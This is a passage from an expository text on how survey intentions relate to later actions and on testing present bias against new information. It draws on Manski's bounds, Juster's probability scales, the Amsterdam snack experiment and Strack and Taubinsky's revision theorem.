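$$\frac{q}{2}\;\le\;P(y=1)\;\le\;\frac{q+1}{2}.$$

If 60 per cent say yes, anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent may act even if nobody forecast badly. The range is always 50 percentage points wide, so we learn rather little from yes-or-no answers, even from perfect forecasters.

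In Manski's extreme example, everyone has a 51 per cent chance of acting. Everyone says yes and 51 per cent act, so the gap is 49 points although nobody made a mistake. A small change in people's chances of acting can also cause a large change in their stated intentions. If everyone's chance fell to 49 per cent, the share saying yes would fall from 100 per cent to zero, while the share acting would fall by two points.

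A forced choice has no comparable limit. If the unhealthy snack were better by 1 with probability 0.99 and worse by 200 otherwise, Ella would choose the healthy one in advance but eat the unhealthy one on 99 Thursdays out of 100. A researcher would therefore be wrong to expect a faultless planner to follow her forced choices at least half the time.

Manski's limits concern probabilities, but a survey records only what happened once. Suppose 10,000 people in a town all say they will be working next year, because each correctly puts a 90 per cent chance on the local mill staying open. The mill closes and none of them works. Every forecast was sound, but the survey has only a single draw of the event that determined whether all 10,000 worked. The limits apply to observed shares only when the events that change people's plans are not too strongly correlated across the population, a condition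 Manski calls the absence of aggregate shocks.

### What graduates and parents went on to do

Manski checked the limits against a survey of Americans who finished high school in 1972. In autumn 1973 they said what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later they reported what they had done. The men's answers were as follows.

| Activity | Of those who expected it, share who did it | Of those who did not expect it, share who did it | Consistent with best-case forecasts? |
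|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 80% | 42% | Yes |
| Academic courses | 67% | 6% | Yes |
| Military service | 67% | 1% | Yes |
| Vocational courses | 16% | 3% | No |
| Homemaking | 9% | 0.4% | No |

The men who expected to work did so far more often than the minimum of one half. But only 16 per cent of the 1,929 men who expected to take vocational or technical courses reported taking them, as did 15 per cent of the women who expected to. The population limits fail as well. Since 17 per cent of the men expected to take such courses, at least 9 per cent of all the men should have taken them, but only 5 per cent did.

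With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation, and Manski could not think of an obvious aggregate shock. The recession that began in the United States in late 1973 seems an unlikely cause, because it should have upset expectations about work most, and those stayed within the limits. The surveys' wording may be part of the explanation. The 1973 survey asked for an answer on every line, while the later one told respondents to circle as many activities as applied. Someone who had taken an evening course alongside a job might have circled only the job.

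Data on births are similarly mixed. In the National Fertility Survey of 1970, 40.5 per cent of women said they intended to have more children, and 34 per cent had more in the next five years. The demographers Westoff and Ryder thought this gap needed explaining, and suggested that the women had not foreseen how bad the times would be for having children. But even if the women's answers were best-case forecasts, the share who had more children could have been anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. Of the women who intended to have more, 66 per cent did, against 12 per cent of those who did not. Both figures are consistent with best-case forecasts, which require at least 50 per cent in the first group and at most 50 per cent in the second.

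The women were much worse at predicting timing. Of those who said they would have their next child within two years, 41 per cent did, compared with 29 per cent of those who said they would not. The 41 per cent is below the minimum of one half for best-case predictions, so the women's answers did not meet that standard unless some common shock delayed births.

The limits test forecasts, so breaking them doesn't show that women who postponed a birth, or men who skipped a course, had come to value it less. Manski derived them only from the idea that "yes" means "more likely than not", without assuming anything about what people want or how they decide. Results outside the limits show that respondents forecast badly, understood the question in some other way, or were affected by a common shock. Naive people whose preferences shift may break the limits because they don't see the shift coming,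 but so may people with stable preferences who underestimate how long it takes to conceive. Sophisticated people with severe present bias stay within the limits even though their preferences shift, because they correctly predict that they will give in.

The assumption of perfect knowledge is also demanding. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that people trying to learn the true probabilities face the same problems as economists, who have to draw conclusions from limited data and often disagree. A teenager predicting the payoff from a college degree has no better evidence than the labour economists who have argued about it for decades. A person can therefore fail the test without having been careless.

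### Asking for a probability

A best-case respondent who says yes could have a 51 per cent chance of acting or a 99 per cent chance. If she states the chance itself, the researcher no longer has to work with limits on it. The average of correct forecasts equals the probability of acting in the group, so in Manski's 51 per cent example everyone would report 51 and the forecast gap would disappear. The researcher can also tell how often to expect a respondent to depart from her own best yes-or-no prediction, which is 49 per cent of the time if she reports 51 per cent and 10 per cent of the time if she reports 90.

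Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, asked consumers how likely they were to buy, decades before this became common. Juster suspected that answers about buying intentions were really judgments of probability. Surveys of intentions had forecast car and appliance sales poorly, and people who said they had no intention of buying made most of the purchases. The surveys had grouped people who were almost certain not to buy with people who were close to deciding, because both had answered "no".

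In July 1964 the US Census Bureau surveyed about 800 households on what they intended to buy. A few days later, interviewers returned to most of them and asked them to rate their chances of buying on a scale from 0 to 10, with each point labeled in words and as a probability, such as "probable (7 in 10)". In January they asked what the households had bought. The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the intentions did. When Juster put both in one regression, the intentions added no explanatory power.

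Most of the improvement came from people who had said no. The 300 households that said they didn't intend to buy a car within a year bought 32 in six months.

| Households with no intention to buy | Number | Cars bought | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero probability for 6, 12 and 24 months | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| Some probability for at least one period | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Everyone who had answered "don't know" to the intentions question was also able to give a probability. Among people who did intend to buy, the probabilities helped less, but the intentions were not much good either. Of the households that said they would "definitely" buy within six months, 42 per cent did, compared with 57 per cent of those that said they would "probably" buy, although each group had at most fourteen households.

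For refrigerators, washing machines and other durables, the advantage of asking about probabilities rather than intentions was less clear. People who said they intended to buy one still bought more often than people who gave the same probability but did not state an intention. Juster wondered whether some respondents with an 80 per cent chance of buying one of four appliances had entered 8 out of 10 for each, when the right answer for each was 2 out of 10.

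The mean car forecast was 12 per cent, but 17 per cent of households bought a car. A strike in the car industry that autumn had reduced the supply of new cars, which should have lowered purchases. Aggregate shocks like this can make good forecasts look bad, but this one should have narrowed the gap, so the true bias was probably larger than 5 points.

A probability forecast allows a stricter check than an intention, because about 70 per cent of the people who say 70 per cent should act. Random errors can cause forecasts to fail this check even if nobody is overconfident. Juster explains that a household that reports certainty can only have overstated its chances, and a household that reports no chance can only have understated them. Random errors will therefore make people at the top of the scale buy less often than they said, and people at the bottom more often.

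The design of the scale also affected the answers. In a pilot study near Detroit, only the midpoint had a number ("about even chance (50-50)"), while the points around it had descriptions such as "slightly better than even chance". Answers clustered at the midpoint, but this cluster disappeared in the 1964 experiment, which put a number on every point. A cluster at 50 per cent may therefore show that respondents found the other choices unhelpful rather than that they were evenly torn.

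Economists largely ignored this approach until the early 1990s. Manski recounts that surveys have since asked people for their chances of losing a job, being a victim of crime, buying durable goods and voting for a candidate. He also suggests letting people give a range, such as "30 to 50 per cent", when they cannot honestly give one number.

### Intending and predicting

So far "intention" has meant a prediction, but in ordinary speech it often means a commitment. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intending to do something differs from believing one will do it. A person who intends to act, unlike one who only predicts that she will, has settled the question. She works out the steps, rejects other plans that would get in the way, and stops weighing alternatives unless something important changes.

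One of Bratman's examples is a person who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go on automatic pilot once he is on his bicycle. He may sincerely intend to stop without believing that he will. If a survey asks whether he intends to go, he can truthfully say yes while putting the chance that he will at 40 per cent. Conversely, a smoker may expect to smoke tomorrow without having decided to.

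This gives another reason why people can fail Manski's test without forecasting badly. If respondents report commitments, nothing requires half of them to follow through. Juster thought that some people who say they definitely plan to buy a car within six months mean that they will buy one if everything works out, which is unlikely to happen by then. The word "plan" can spoil even a numerical scale. In an earlier experiment on household savings, interviewers handed out a card labelled "Plan-o-meter", on which 0 meant "no plans at all". Someone with a fair chance of replacing a failing car, but no plan to do so, would have had to answer 0. Juster concluded that the experiment had measured intentions, not probabilities.

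A forced choice does not measure commitment in Bratman's sense either. Ella would choose the healthy snack if she had to decide now, but she does not have to. Since waiting has no downside for her and she will know more on Thursday, she can sensibly leave the question open, without yet intending to choose either snack.

Economists have also treated plans in different ways. In *Beyond Beta-Delta*, Beshears, Milkman and Schwartzstein observe that a plan in standard models could mean either the course of action a person most prefers for each contingency or the one she believes she will follow. They add that a real plan may be neither. Someone who tends to lose track of things might write down a Friday deadline even though she expects to finish on Monday and would be content with that. Missing the deadline would not be evidence that her preferences had changed, because she set it to get herself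 to start.

### When asking changes the action

Making a plan can also affect what a person does. Beshears and colleagues describe field studies that prompted people to plan when, where and how they would vote or get a flu shot. The prompts raised follow-through without changing the incentives to act. They worked especially well for people who were more likely to forget, such as the elderly and parents, which suggests that part of the original gap was execution failure.

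A plan may also affect action in ways other than through memory. People dislike breaking explicit commitments, and may feel that falling short of a goal is a loss. In that case the plan changes $V$ itself, because it makes not acting worse. A person may also make a plan for no good reason and then stick to it. In Beshears and colleagues' example, a diner who has just seen an advertisement for chicken plans to order it, and then becomes reluctant to switch to fish. A researcher who saw that her action matched her plan would think the plan had recorded her preference, when it may have created it.

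A survey can have this effect without asking for any details. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, cite earlier studies in which people asked about their buying intentions later bought more than similar people who were not asked. The effect was smaller for people who had experience with the product. If asking makes people more likely to do what they said, the gap between plans and actions will be smaller among people surveyed than among people who were not.

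Sun and Morwitz built a model to separate several reasons why intentions and purchases differ. It has three parts.

- Each household has a true intention, which depends on things like income and family size. With some probability it instead gives an answer that ignores its true intention, and the survey records whichever of the two is higher. All misreporting is therefore exaggeration.
- The tendency to buy depends on the household's true intention at the time of the survey and on any changes in its circumstances since then. The weight on the true intention can differ from 1, which Sun and Morwitz interpret as the effect of asking.
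- Other influences on the intention and the purchase are correlated, but not perfectly. These might include a product being out of stock or a search taking longer than the buyer expected.

They fitted the model to surveys of 2,000 American households about cars and 3,315 about personal computers. In the car survey, 9.9 per cent said they would buy within a year and 5.0 per cent did. For computers, which were still new in 1986, the figures were 21.5 and 12.2 per cent.

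Both results fall just within Manski's limits for a population, which for cars allow purchases as low as 4.9 per cent. But the car figures can hardly come from best-case forecasters. If at least half of the intending buyers had bought a car, they would have accounted for at least 4.9 of the 5.0 per cent of households that bought one. Fewer than one in a thousand of the other households could have bought one. In Juster's experiment, 11 per cent of the households without an intention to buy bought a car in only six months. The two surveys may have counted purchases differently, but it is hard to believe that the true figure for such households in 1989 was close to zero.

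Exaggeration explains most of the gap between intentions and purchases in Sun and Morwitz's estimates. On average, a household had a 4.8 per cent chance of claiming that it would buy a car whatever its true intention. If 5.3 per cent truly intended to buy, the share saying so would be about 0.048 + 0.952 × 0.053 = 0.098, close to the 9.9 per cent in the survey. After correction for exaggeration, intentions and purchases almost agree. In the computer data, leaving exaggeration out of the model worsened its fit more than leaving out changes in circumstances or assuming no correlation between the other influences on intention and purchase.

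New information may still have been important despite these estimates. In the computer survey the model could use only two changes in circumstances, buying a car and changing the type of residence, and the car survey recorded no changes at all. Any other news falls into the unexplained part, together with forgetting, bad forecasts and shifts in preference. Sun and Morwitz say that the model probably does not describe how people form and report their intentions. It predicts purchases better than the older models they compared it with, which is useful to a car maker, but it does not explain why a particular household departed from its plan.

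### Choosing the question

The right question depends on what the researcher wants to learn, but a few rules apply widely.

- To predict what people will do, ask for a chance out of 100. Ask about the action itself and avoid the words "plan" and "intend", which invite people to report a commitment or a wish. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* ends with two further suggestions that the Census Bureau was still testing: to have people think through the relevant considerations first, and to label the scale with numbers alone.
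- To learn what someone prefers while planning, ask for a forced choice and keep the date of the outcome fixed. "What would you choose now for next Thursday?" is a suitable question. "What would you choose if it were Thursday today?" brings the pleasure and effort into the present, where present bias would already affect the answer.
- To allow for new information, describe the two or three situations most likely to change the decision. For each one, ask both what the person would choose now and what she will do, and also how likely she thinks the situation is.
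- Ask about exactly the action that the later record will show, with the same dates, options and answer categories. Otherwise a gap like the one for vocational courses may come from the questionnaire.
- Leave a random part of the group unasked and record what they do. If 40 per cent of the people who stated a plan act and only 34 per cent of the others do, asking has probably raised the rate by about 6 points, within sampling error.
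- Before looking at the actions, write down how large a gap a faultless respondent could show. For someone who predicts yes or no, it is half the time. For someone who gives a 70 per cent chance, it is 30 per cent of the time. A forced choice sets no limit short of always, unless the researcher also knows what the person might learn before acting and how much it would matter to her.

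## Testing whether new information can explain a revision

A forced choice can differ from the later action 99 times out of 100 even if the planner makes no mistakes, so the size of a gap cannot show that the planner's preferences changed. The direction of the gap looks like better evidence. If people who plan to eat fruit keep choosing chocolate, while hardly anyone who plans to eat chocolate switches to fruit, it is hard to see how new information could explain this.

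Researchers study the direction of gaps with revision designs. They ask someone to choose in advance, then let her choose again from the same options when it is time to act. They usually tell her that either choice may count, which gives her a reason to answer honestly both times. In an experiment on tedious work by the economists Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, for example, the advance choice had a 10 per cent chance of counting and the later choice 90 per cent. Other studies have looked at choices about film rentals, financial plans and opioids. These designs are attractive because they might detect present bias even in naive people, who don't know they have it.

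### Free snacks in Amsterdam

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose either fruit or something unhealthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, to receive a week later at a stated time of day. When the researchers returned, they claimed not to know what anyone had chosen and let everyone pick again. Participants did not expect this second choice, and they always received the snack they picked then.

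The researchers made each visit either just after lunch, when most people had eaten enough, or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. This gave them four groups of 50.

| When planning | When eating | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to unhealthy | Of the others, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 | 82% | 5% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 23 | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 28 | 69% | 0% |
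| Satisfied | Satisfied | 37 | 62% | 8% |

About half of the participants chose fruit in advance, and about a fifth chose it on the day. About 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit switched, compared with about 5 of the other 101.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute the shift to present bias. The unhealthy snacks give more pleasure immediately and the fruit does more good later, so putting extra weight on the present can reverse a person's ranking of them when the snack arrives.

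New information can also change people's minds, but on the usual view it should change them about equally often in both directions. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* argue that someone who has just had a salad may want a burger, but that such changes "should be distributed randomly", whereas many experiments find that choices move one way.

### The same pattern without a change in preference

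Strack and Taubinsky reject this argument. Everyone in their example population has Ella's tastes and her 20 per cent chance of overeating, but 62 per cent already know how they will feel on the day.

| | Share of population | Choose healthy in advance | Choose healthy on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already know | 62% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Do not know yet | 38% | 38% | 7.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50.4% | 20% |

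Everyone who switches chooses the unhealthy snack, although nobody's preferences change and nobody makes a bad forecast. In total, 38 per cent of people don't yet know how they will feel, and about a fifth of them keep the healthy snack, so the share who switch is 0.38 × 0.8, or 30.4 per cent. The July 2022 working paper mistakenly gives this share as 38 per cent, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

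The population with 38 per cent uninformed fits the overall shares better than it fits the individual switches. Only 60 per cent of its healthy planners change their minds, compared with about 71 per cent in Amsterdam, and none of its members switch towards fruit. But we can match those figures too. Suppose everyone who planned to eat fruit had a 71 per cent chance of wanting something unhealthy on the day. Fruit would still be the right advance choice if getting the wrong snack mattered, on average, at least 71/29 (about 2.4) times as much on the other 29 per cent of days as on days when they wanted something unhealthy.

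In the two groups that were hungry when eating, the same calculation gives 82/18, or about 4.6. The choices cannot rule out such a ratio, because they show which snack someone wanted but not how much she wanted it. Still, the ratio seems high for fruit at five in the afternoon. Read and van Leeuwen add that people who were hungry when planning for a hungry afternoon could judge from the appetite they already had. Nine of the eleven who planned to eat fruit in that group switched anyway. Present bias is the more natural explanation for them, although knowing about one's hunger doesn't rule out other surprises, such as an unusually heavy lunch.

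The experiment's evidence against faultless planning comes from comparing advance choices with one another. Among people who would not be hungry when the snack arrived, 44 per cent of those who were hungry when planning chose something unhealthy, compared with 26 per cent of those who had just eaten. Hunger today is a very poor guide to appetite at a fixed hour next week. If the groups were otherwise alike, many people mispredicted what they would want because they let their current hunger influence their choice.

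### Which reversals rule out time consistency

Strack and Taubinsky asked which patterns new information could never produce. In their model, a person ranks a finite set of options in advance and again on the day. $x \succ_0 y$ means that she prefers $x$ to $y$ in advance, and $x \succ_z y$ means that she prefers $x$ to $y$ on the day in situation $z$. Each situation $z$ has probability $f_z > 0$. The analyst doesn't see the situations but knows how often each later ranking occurs, as if he had watched the same person in the same position infinitely often.

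Her choices are consistent with steady preferences and correct forecasts if some utility function $u_z(x)$ satisfies both of these conditions for every pair of options:

$$x \succ_z y \iff u_z(x) > u_z(y)$$

$$x \succ_0 y \iff \sum_z f_z\,u_z(x) > \sum_z f_z\,u_z(y)$$

The first condition is that she picks the option with the highest utility for her on the day. The second is that she plans by averaging those same utilities, weighted by the true probabilities.

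The conditions fail if she prefers fruit to chocolate in advance but chocolate in every situation that can arise. Chocolate then has the higher utility each time, so it must also have the higher average utility. This is a dominance violation, with $x \succ_0 y$ but $y \succ_z x$ for every $z$. In the published version, Strack and Taubinsky call it a sure direct preference reversal.

A cyclic dominance violation involves more than two options. Suppose we ask someone only two questions in advance about how many hours she wants to work on Saturday, and two different questions on Saturday itself.

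- In advance, she prefers 4 hours to 2, and 1 hour to 3.
- On Saturday, whatever the situation, she prefers 2 hours to 1, and 3 hours to 4.

We never ask her about the same pair twice, so she never reverses a ranking. But her average utilities would have to satisfy $u(4)>u(2)>u(1)>u(3)>u(4)$, which is impossible.

Could other, less obvious patterns also rule out time consistency? Strack and Taubinsky prove that none can if the options lie on a line, such as hours of work, and the later rankings are strict and single-peaked. Single-peaked means that the person has a favourite amount and likes an option less the further it lies from that amount in either direction. With only two options, every strict ranking is single-peaked. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

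1. The data are consistent with steady preferences and correct forecasts if and only if they contain no cyclic dominance violation.
2. If the advance ranking covers every pair of options, the data are consistent if and only if they contain no simple dominance violation.

So with a complete advance ranking, only a reversal that happens with probability one rules out time consistency. The test does not use the probabilities $f_z$. Someone who breaks her plan on 99 days out of 100 passes, as does someone who breaks it on 10, because the analyst can always suppose that the hundredth day matters enough to her. Strack and Taubinsky repeat this conclusion in the abstract of their 2026 journal article and add that such stark reversals are rare. In the four Amsterdam groups, between 62 and 82 per cent of the fruit planners switched, so all four groups pass.

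### Why the theorem holds

With two options, we can make the exceptional day as important as we need. It is less obvious that we can do this for a hundred options at once, since changing one utility may change how other options compare.

To prove it, suppose that no utility function fits. Then no set of utilities $u_0$ that represents the advance ranking is also a set of average utilities $\bar u$ that the later rankings allow. Both collections of utilities are convex, which means that a mixture of two members is also a member. Geometry then guarantees a flat surface that separates them. In other words, there are weights $p(x)$, not all zero and adding up to zero, such that

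$$\sum_x p(x)\,u_0(x) \;\ge\; 0 \;\ge\; \sum_x p(x)\,\bar u(x)$$

for every $u_0$ and every $\bar u$, with at least one of the two inequalities always strict.

Take the option $w$ that she ranks lowest in advance. We can make $u_0(w)$ as low as we like without changing that ranking. If $p(w)$ were positive, a low enough $u_0(w)$ would violate the left-hand inequality, so $p(w)$ is at most zero.

If $w$ beats some other option in every situation on the day, that pair is a simple dominance violation and the proof is finished. Otherwise, we can lower the average later utility of $w$ as far as we like without changing any other option's average. If $p(w)$ were negative, this would break the right-hand inequality. So $p(w)$ is zero, and we can drop $w$ and repeat the argument with one option fewer. Once only two options remain, their weights are equal and opposite, so they are a simple dominance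 violation.

Lowering $w$ on its own requires single-peaked preferences. If $w$ is at one end of the line, she likes it least in some situation, and we lower it there. If $w$ is in the middle, she likes it less than the leftmost option in one situation. She then likes everything to the left of $w$ better than $w$ and everything to its right, so in that situation we can lower $w$ and everything to its right without changing the ranking. In another situation she likes $w$ less than the rightmost option, so there we lower $w$ and everything to its left. We choose the two reductions so that each lowers the averages of the options it affects by the same amount, then add that amount back to every option. Only $w$ ends up lower than it started.

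This freedom permits some odd plans. Suppose someone can do 0, 50 or 100 pages of work today. On hard days their utilities are 10, 1 and 0, and on equally likely easy days they are 0, 1 and 10. The averages are 5, 1 and 5, so they rank 50 pages last in advance, even though they never rank it last on the day. An analyst may assume that each extra page adds less utility than the one before, which makes utility strictly concave. The advance ranking must then be single-peaked too, which rules out this plan. Strack and Taubinsky show in their Theorem 2 that, when the advance and on-the-day rankings are both single-peaked, only a simple dominance violation rules out concave, time-consistent preferences.

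When options have no natural order, subtler contradictions are possible. Relabelled as six snacks, another of their examples looks like this:

| When | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In advance | F, E, D, C, B, A |
| On the day, situation 1 | E, D, A, F, C, B |
| On the day, situation 2 | C, F, E, B, A, D |

No time-consistent person could hold these rankings, even though no pair of snacks reverses in both situations. In situation 1, the person prefers E to D, A to F and C to B. In situation 2, they prefer C to F, E to B and A to D. In both situations, then, A, C and E together have more utility than B, D and F. But in advance the person prefers F to E, D to C and B to A, so B, D and F together have more. The general test compares lotteries, which here are an equal chance of A, C or E and an equal chance of B, D or F.

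### What a 45 per cent allocation says about present bias

Many revision designs aim to estimate $\beta$, which takes more than showing that it is below 1. Strack and Taubinsky illustrate the difficulty with a person who divides one unit of work between two weeks. In advance, she plans to do half of it in the first week. When that week arrives, she does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

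Under the assumed distribution, she does more than half about a third of the time. Her revisions therefore don't all go in one direction, and they contain no simple dominance violation.

If she does a fraction $x$ of the work this week, it costs her $\theta_1 x^\gamma$ now and $\theta_2(1-x)^\gamma$ next week. The $\theta$s describe how hard the two weeks are, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. When planning, she minimises the expected total. When the work begins, she multiplies next week's cost by $\beta$, so her best choice satisfies

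$$(\gamma-1)\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \log\frac{E_1[\theta_2]}{E_1[\theta_1]} + \log\beta$$

where $E_1$ is her expectation at that moment. The average of $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$ is about −0.2. To find $\beta$, the analyst also needs the average of the middle term, which depends on what she learned after making the plan.

The standard regression in such studies treats that average as zero. This is correct if she learns about both weeks when the work begins, and the two weeks' difficulties are independent and equally uncertain. With $\gamma=2$, $\log\beta$ is then −0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.82.

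Suppose instead that she already knew how hard this week would be and only now learns about next week. The model gives $\theta_2$ a lognormal distribution, in which a few terrible weeks raise the average, so next week usually turns out easier than average. She would therefore usually postpone some work even without present bias. This explains part of the shortfall, so the estimate of $\beta$ rises to 0.93. If she is uncertain only about this week, this week usually turns out easier than average, and without present bias she would usually do more than half the work. Since she does less, the estimate falls to 0.72, which means stronger present bias.

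| What she learns when the work begins | $\beta$ if $\gamma=2$ | $\beta$ if $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both weeks are, with equal and independent uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard next week is | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard this week is, which says nothing about next week | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard this week is, and next week tends to exaggerate it ($\alpha=1.5$) | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard this week is, and next week tends to repeat part of it ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.56 | 0.15 |

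In the last two rows, $\log\theta_2$ equals $\alpha\log\theta_1$ plus an independent shock. All ten estimates fit the same record exactly, yet they range from her hardly caring about next week to her caring about it eight times as much as about this week.

The most extreme values require very large surprises, although Strack and Taubinsky call the assumptions equally plausible. By the formulas in their supplemental appendix, 0.15 and 8.17 both require $\log\theta_1$ to have a standard deviation of 2. In a week one standard deviation harder than usual, the same work would then be about 7.4 times as burdensome. For the estimates of 0.82 and 0.67, the corresponding factors are about 1.4 and 2.

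Knowing something about the surprises can narrow the range of possible values for $\beta$. If we know that $\gamma=2$ and that the two weeks' difficulties are independent, $\beta$ must lie between 0.72 and 0.93, whichever week is more uncertain, so the agent is present-biased. If $\gamma=3$, we can't conclude this, because $\beta$ would be 1 if the news about next week had nine times the variance of the news about this week.

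### How large are the surprises?

If nothing unexpected happened between plan and action, there would be only one situation $z$, and any strict reversal would rule out time consistency. The theorem therefore matters less if taste shocks are small, as they may well be when people choose between fruit and chocolate a week ahead.

Strack and Taubinsky examine studies that measured the same people twice. If people's revisions differed only because of stable differences in present bias, those who revised most on the first occasion should also revise most on the second. In a study of food choice by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on one occasion was only weakly correlated with their tendency to do so on the other, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.33. In the experiment on tedious work, the correlation between two estimates of each person's $\beta$ was −0.08,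 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.15.

They square these correlations and conclude that stable differences explain 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in food revisions and at most 2 per cent in work revisions. Squaring probably understates the share. If each measurement is the sum of a stable part and an independent disturbance, and the disturbances are equally large on both occasions, the stable share equals the correlation itself. That share is 20 to 33 per cent for food and up to 15 per cent for work, so most of the variation still comes from something that doesn't repeat.

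A revision may also come from careless choices rather than new information. Strack and Taubinsky think noise is unlikely to explain the revisions in the work experiment, because planned and revised allocations had correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. But when two measurements agree closely, modest errors in each can account for much of the small difference between them.

A low correlation also doesn't suggest that $\beta$ is close to 1. If everyone had a $\beta$ of 0.8, there would be no stable differences between people, yet the whole group would still drift towards immediate pleasure. The repeat correlations are good evidence that disturbances are large compared with the differences between people, but they don't measure the average person's present bias.

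Some evidence points away from shocks as the reason for revisions. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues let people in rural Malawi revise earlier choices about when to receive money. People who had shown more present bias in an earlier survey were more likely to move money towards the present, as were people randomly assigned to revise closer to the first payment date. The study found little sign that household shocks made a difference. This supports a role for present bias, at least with money, which Strack and Taubinsky suggest may be less subject to taste shocks than food or work. But closeness to the payment date is an imperfect test of present bias, since an urgent need for cash matters more to someone who can have the money now.

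Strack and Taubinsky also doubt that coincidence explains why reversals in most studies favour immediate gratification. They think this pattern, like any careful correlation, should make researchers somewhat more confident in present bias but does not prove it.

### Why commitment contracts do not settle it

A commitment contract, like Strotz's arrangement for his salary, restricts a person's later options or makes some of them more expensive. We might hope to distinguish present bias from new information by looking at both how someone revises her plans and whether she accepts such a contract.

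In the work experiment, people who wanted a restriction had lower estimates of $\beta$, averaging 0.86 in the first round compared with 0.96 for the others. But these averages count every revision as a sign of preference. If taste shocks can multiply the cost of work in either week, a group's true $\beta$ could be anywhere between its lowest and highest individual estimates. Even after Strack and Taubinsky drop the top and bottom tenth of estimates, the first-round range is 0.44 to 1.11 for those who wanted the restriction and 0.73 to 1.13 for those who didn't, so either group could be strongly present-biased or time-consistent.

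Declining a contract is weak evidence because uncertainty makes flexibility valuable. Fay, for example, has a $\beta$ of 0.7 and knows it. An unhealthy snack always does her 5 units of harm later, but the immediate pleasure varies.

| Kind of day | Chance | Value of the unhealthy snack, judged in advance | Judged on the day | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 0.7 × 5 = 0.5 | Unhealthy |
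| Celebration | 0.4 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 − 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | Unhealthy |
| After overeating | 0.2 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 0.7 × 5 = −3.5 | Healthy |

If Fay had to choose one snack in advance, she would choose the healthy one, which counts as zero, because the unhealthy one would be worth −0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = −0.6. But she would turn down a contract that bound her to the healthy snack, because if she stays free she expects −0.4 from ordinary days and 0.8 from celebrations, for a total of 0.4.

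Ella, the time-consistent woman from the snack example, would also choose the healthy snack in advance, eat the unhealthy one 80 per cent of the time and turn down the contract. An analyst who knew all three facts about each woman could not tell which one is present-biased.

Accepting a contract is stronger evidence, but it can mislead. People sometimes accept one because they are confused, and someone with a $\beta$ above 1, who gives the present too little weight, may also want one. In November 2021, Strack and Taubinsky wrote that taking up a commitment contract unambiguously rules out time consistency, but by July 2022 they warned that noisy decisions can produce false positives. We also can't work out how large someone's $\beta$ is from whether she accepts.

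### Running the test

The theorem leads to a short procedure for records that pair an advance choice with a later one.

1. Separate people by what they chose in advance, because fruit planners and chocolate planners can have different reasons to revise.
2. In each group, look for two options that people ranked one way in advance and the opposite way in every later record. If the options lie on a scale and the records show only each person's favourite, this means that every later choice falls on the same side of the plan.
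3. If the advance questions covered only some pairs, look for cycles as well. If the options have no natural order, compare lotteries, as with the six snacks.
4. Make sure the later records come from separate occasions, since a common shock such as an office party counts as a single draw.
5. For a choice between two options, calculate how much the exceptions would have to matter. If a share $q$ of the group switches, a time-consistent explanation needs the average stake among those who don't switch to be at least $q/(1-q)$ times the average stake among those who do.

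The last step is useful because no finite record can show that a reversal happens with probability one. If 100 independent records contain no exception, the chance of an exception could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A time-consistent person would then make the original plan only if the exceptional days mattered about 32 times as much as the others. That ratio may be absurd for a choice of snack but reasonable for a decision to insure a house.

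Passing the test means only that steady preferences and some news could have produced the record. Someone with severe present bias will pass if she occasionally keeps to her plan, even by accident. The analyst therefore needs a defensible assumption about what she learned and when before reporting that her preferences are stable or giving an estimate of $\beta$. Prices for each option would help him measure how much she cares.

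Failing the test means that news and taste shocks alone cannot explain the revisions. It doesn't establish a preference-driven deviation, because someone who forecasts her circumstances badly can fail in the same way. So can someone for whom resisting temptation takes effort, since having chocolate within reach makes refusing it harder. If the later record shows whether she did something she had to do, rather than what she chose when asked again, she may also have forgotten.

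The test is much stronger when the agent states what she will do in each situation she might face. The more surprises the description of a situation rules out, the fewer unstated exceptions a time-consistent person can have in mind. If the description rules out all surprises, she fails the test if she deliberately reverses her plan even once.

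## Measuring a shift in preference

Someone can break her plan on 99 days out of 100 and still be time-consistent if the remaining day matters enough to her. A researcher can check whether it matters that much by asking her for prices.

### A price for the healthy snack

Strack and Taubinsky show how this works by adding money to the choice between a healthy and an unhealthy snack. A researcher asks a woman how much money she would give up to get the snack she prefers, first a week ahead and then again on the day. The money comes out of a payment she will receive some time after both answers. The researcher can offer her a list of choices, such as the healthy snack with $2 taken off the payment or the unhealthy one with the full payment, and carry out one of her choices at random, so that she has no reason to misstate her price.

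A week ahead, she would give up $1 to have the healthy snack. On the day, there is an 80 per cent chance that she feels normal and would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack, which makes her price for the healthy one −$1. There is a 20 per cent chance that she has overeaten and would give up $5 for the healthy one. Her average price on the day is therefore

$$0.2\times 5-0.8\times 1=0.20.$$

If she is time-consistent and forecasts correctly, her advance price should equal this average, by the law of iterated expectations. The average is 20 cents, but she offered a dollar.

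Her choices alone would have shown nothing wrong, because she keeps to the healthy snack one time in five.

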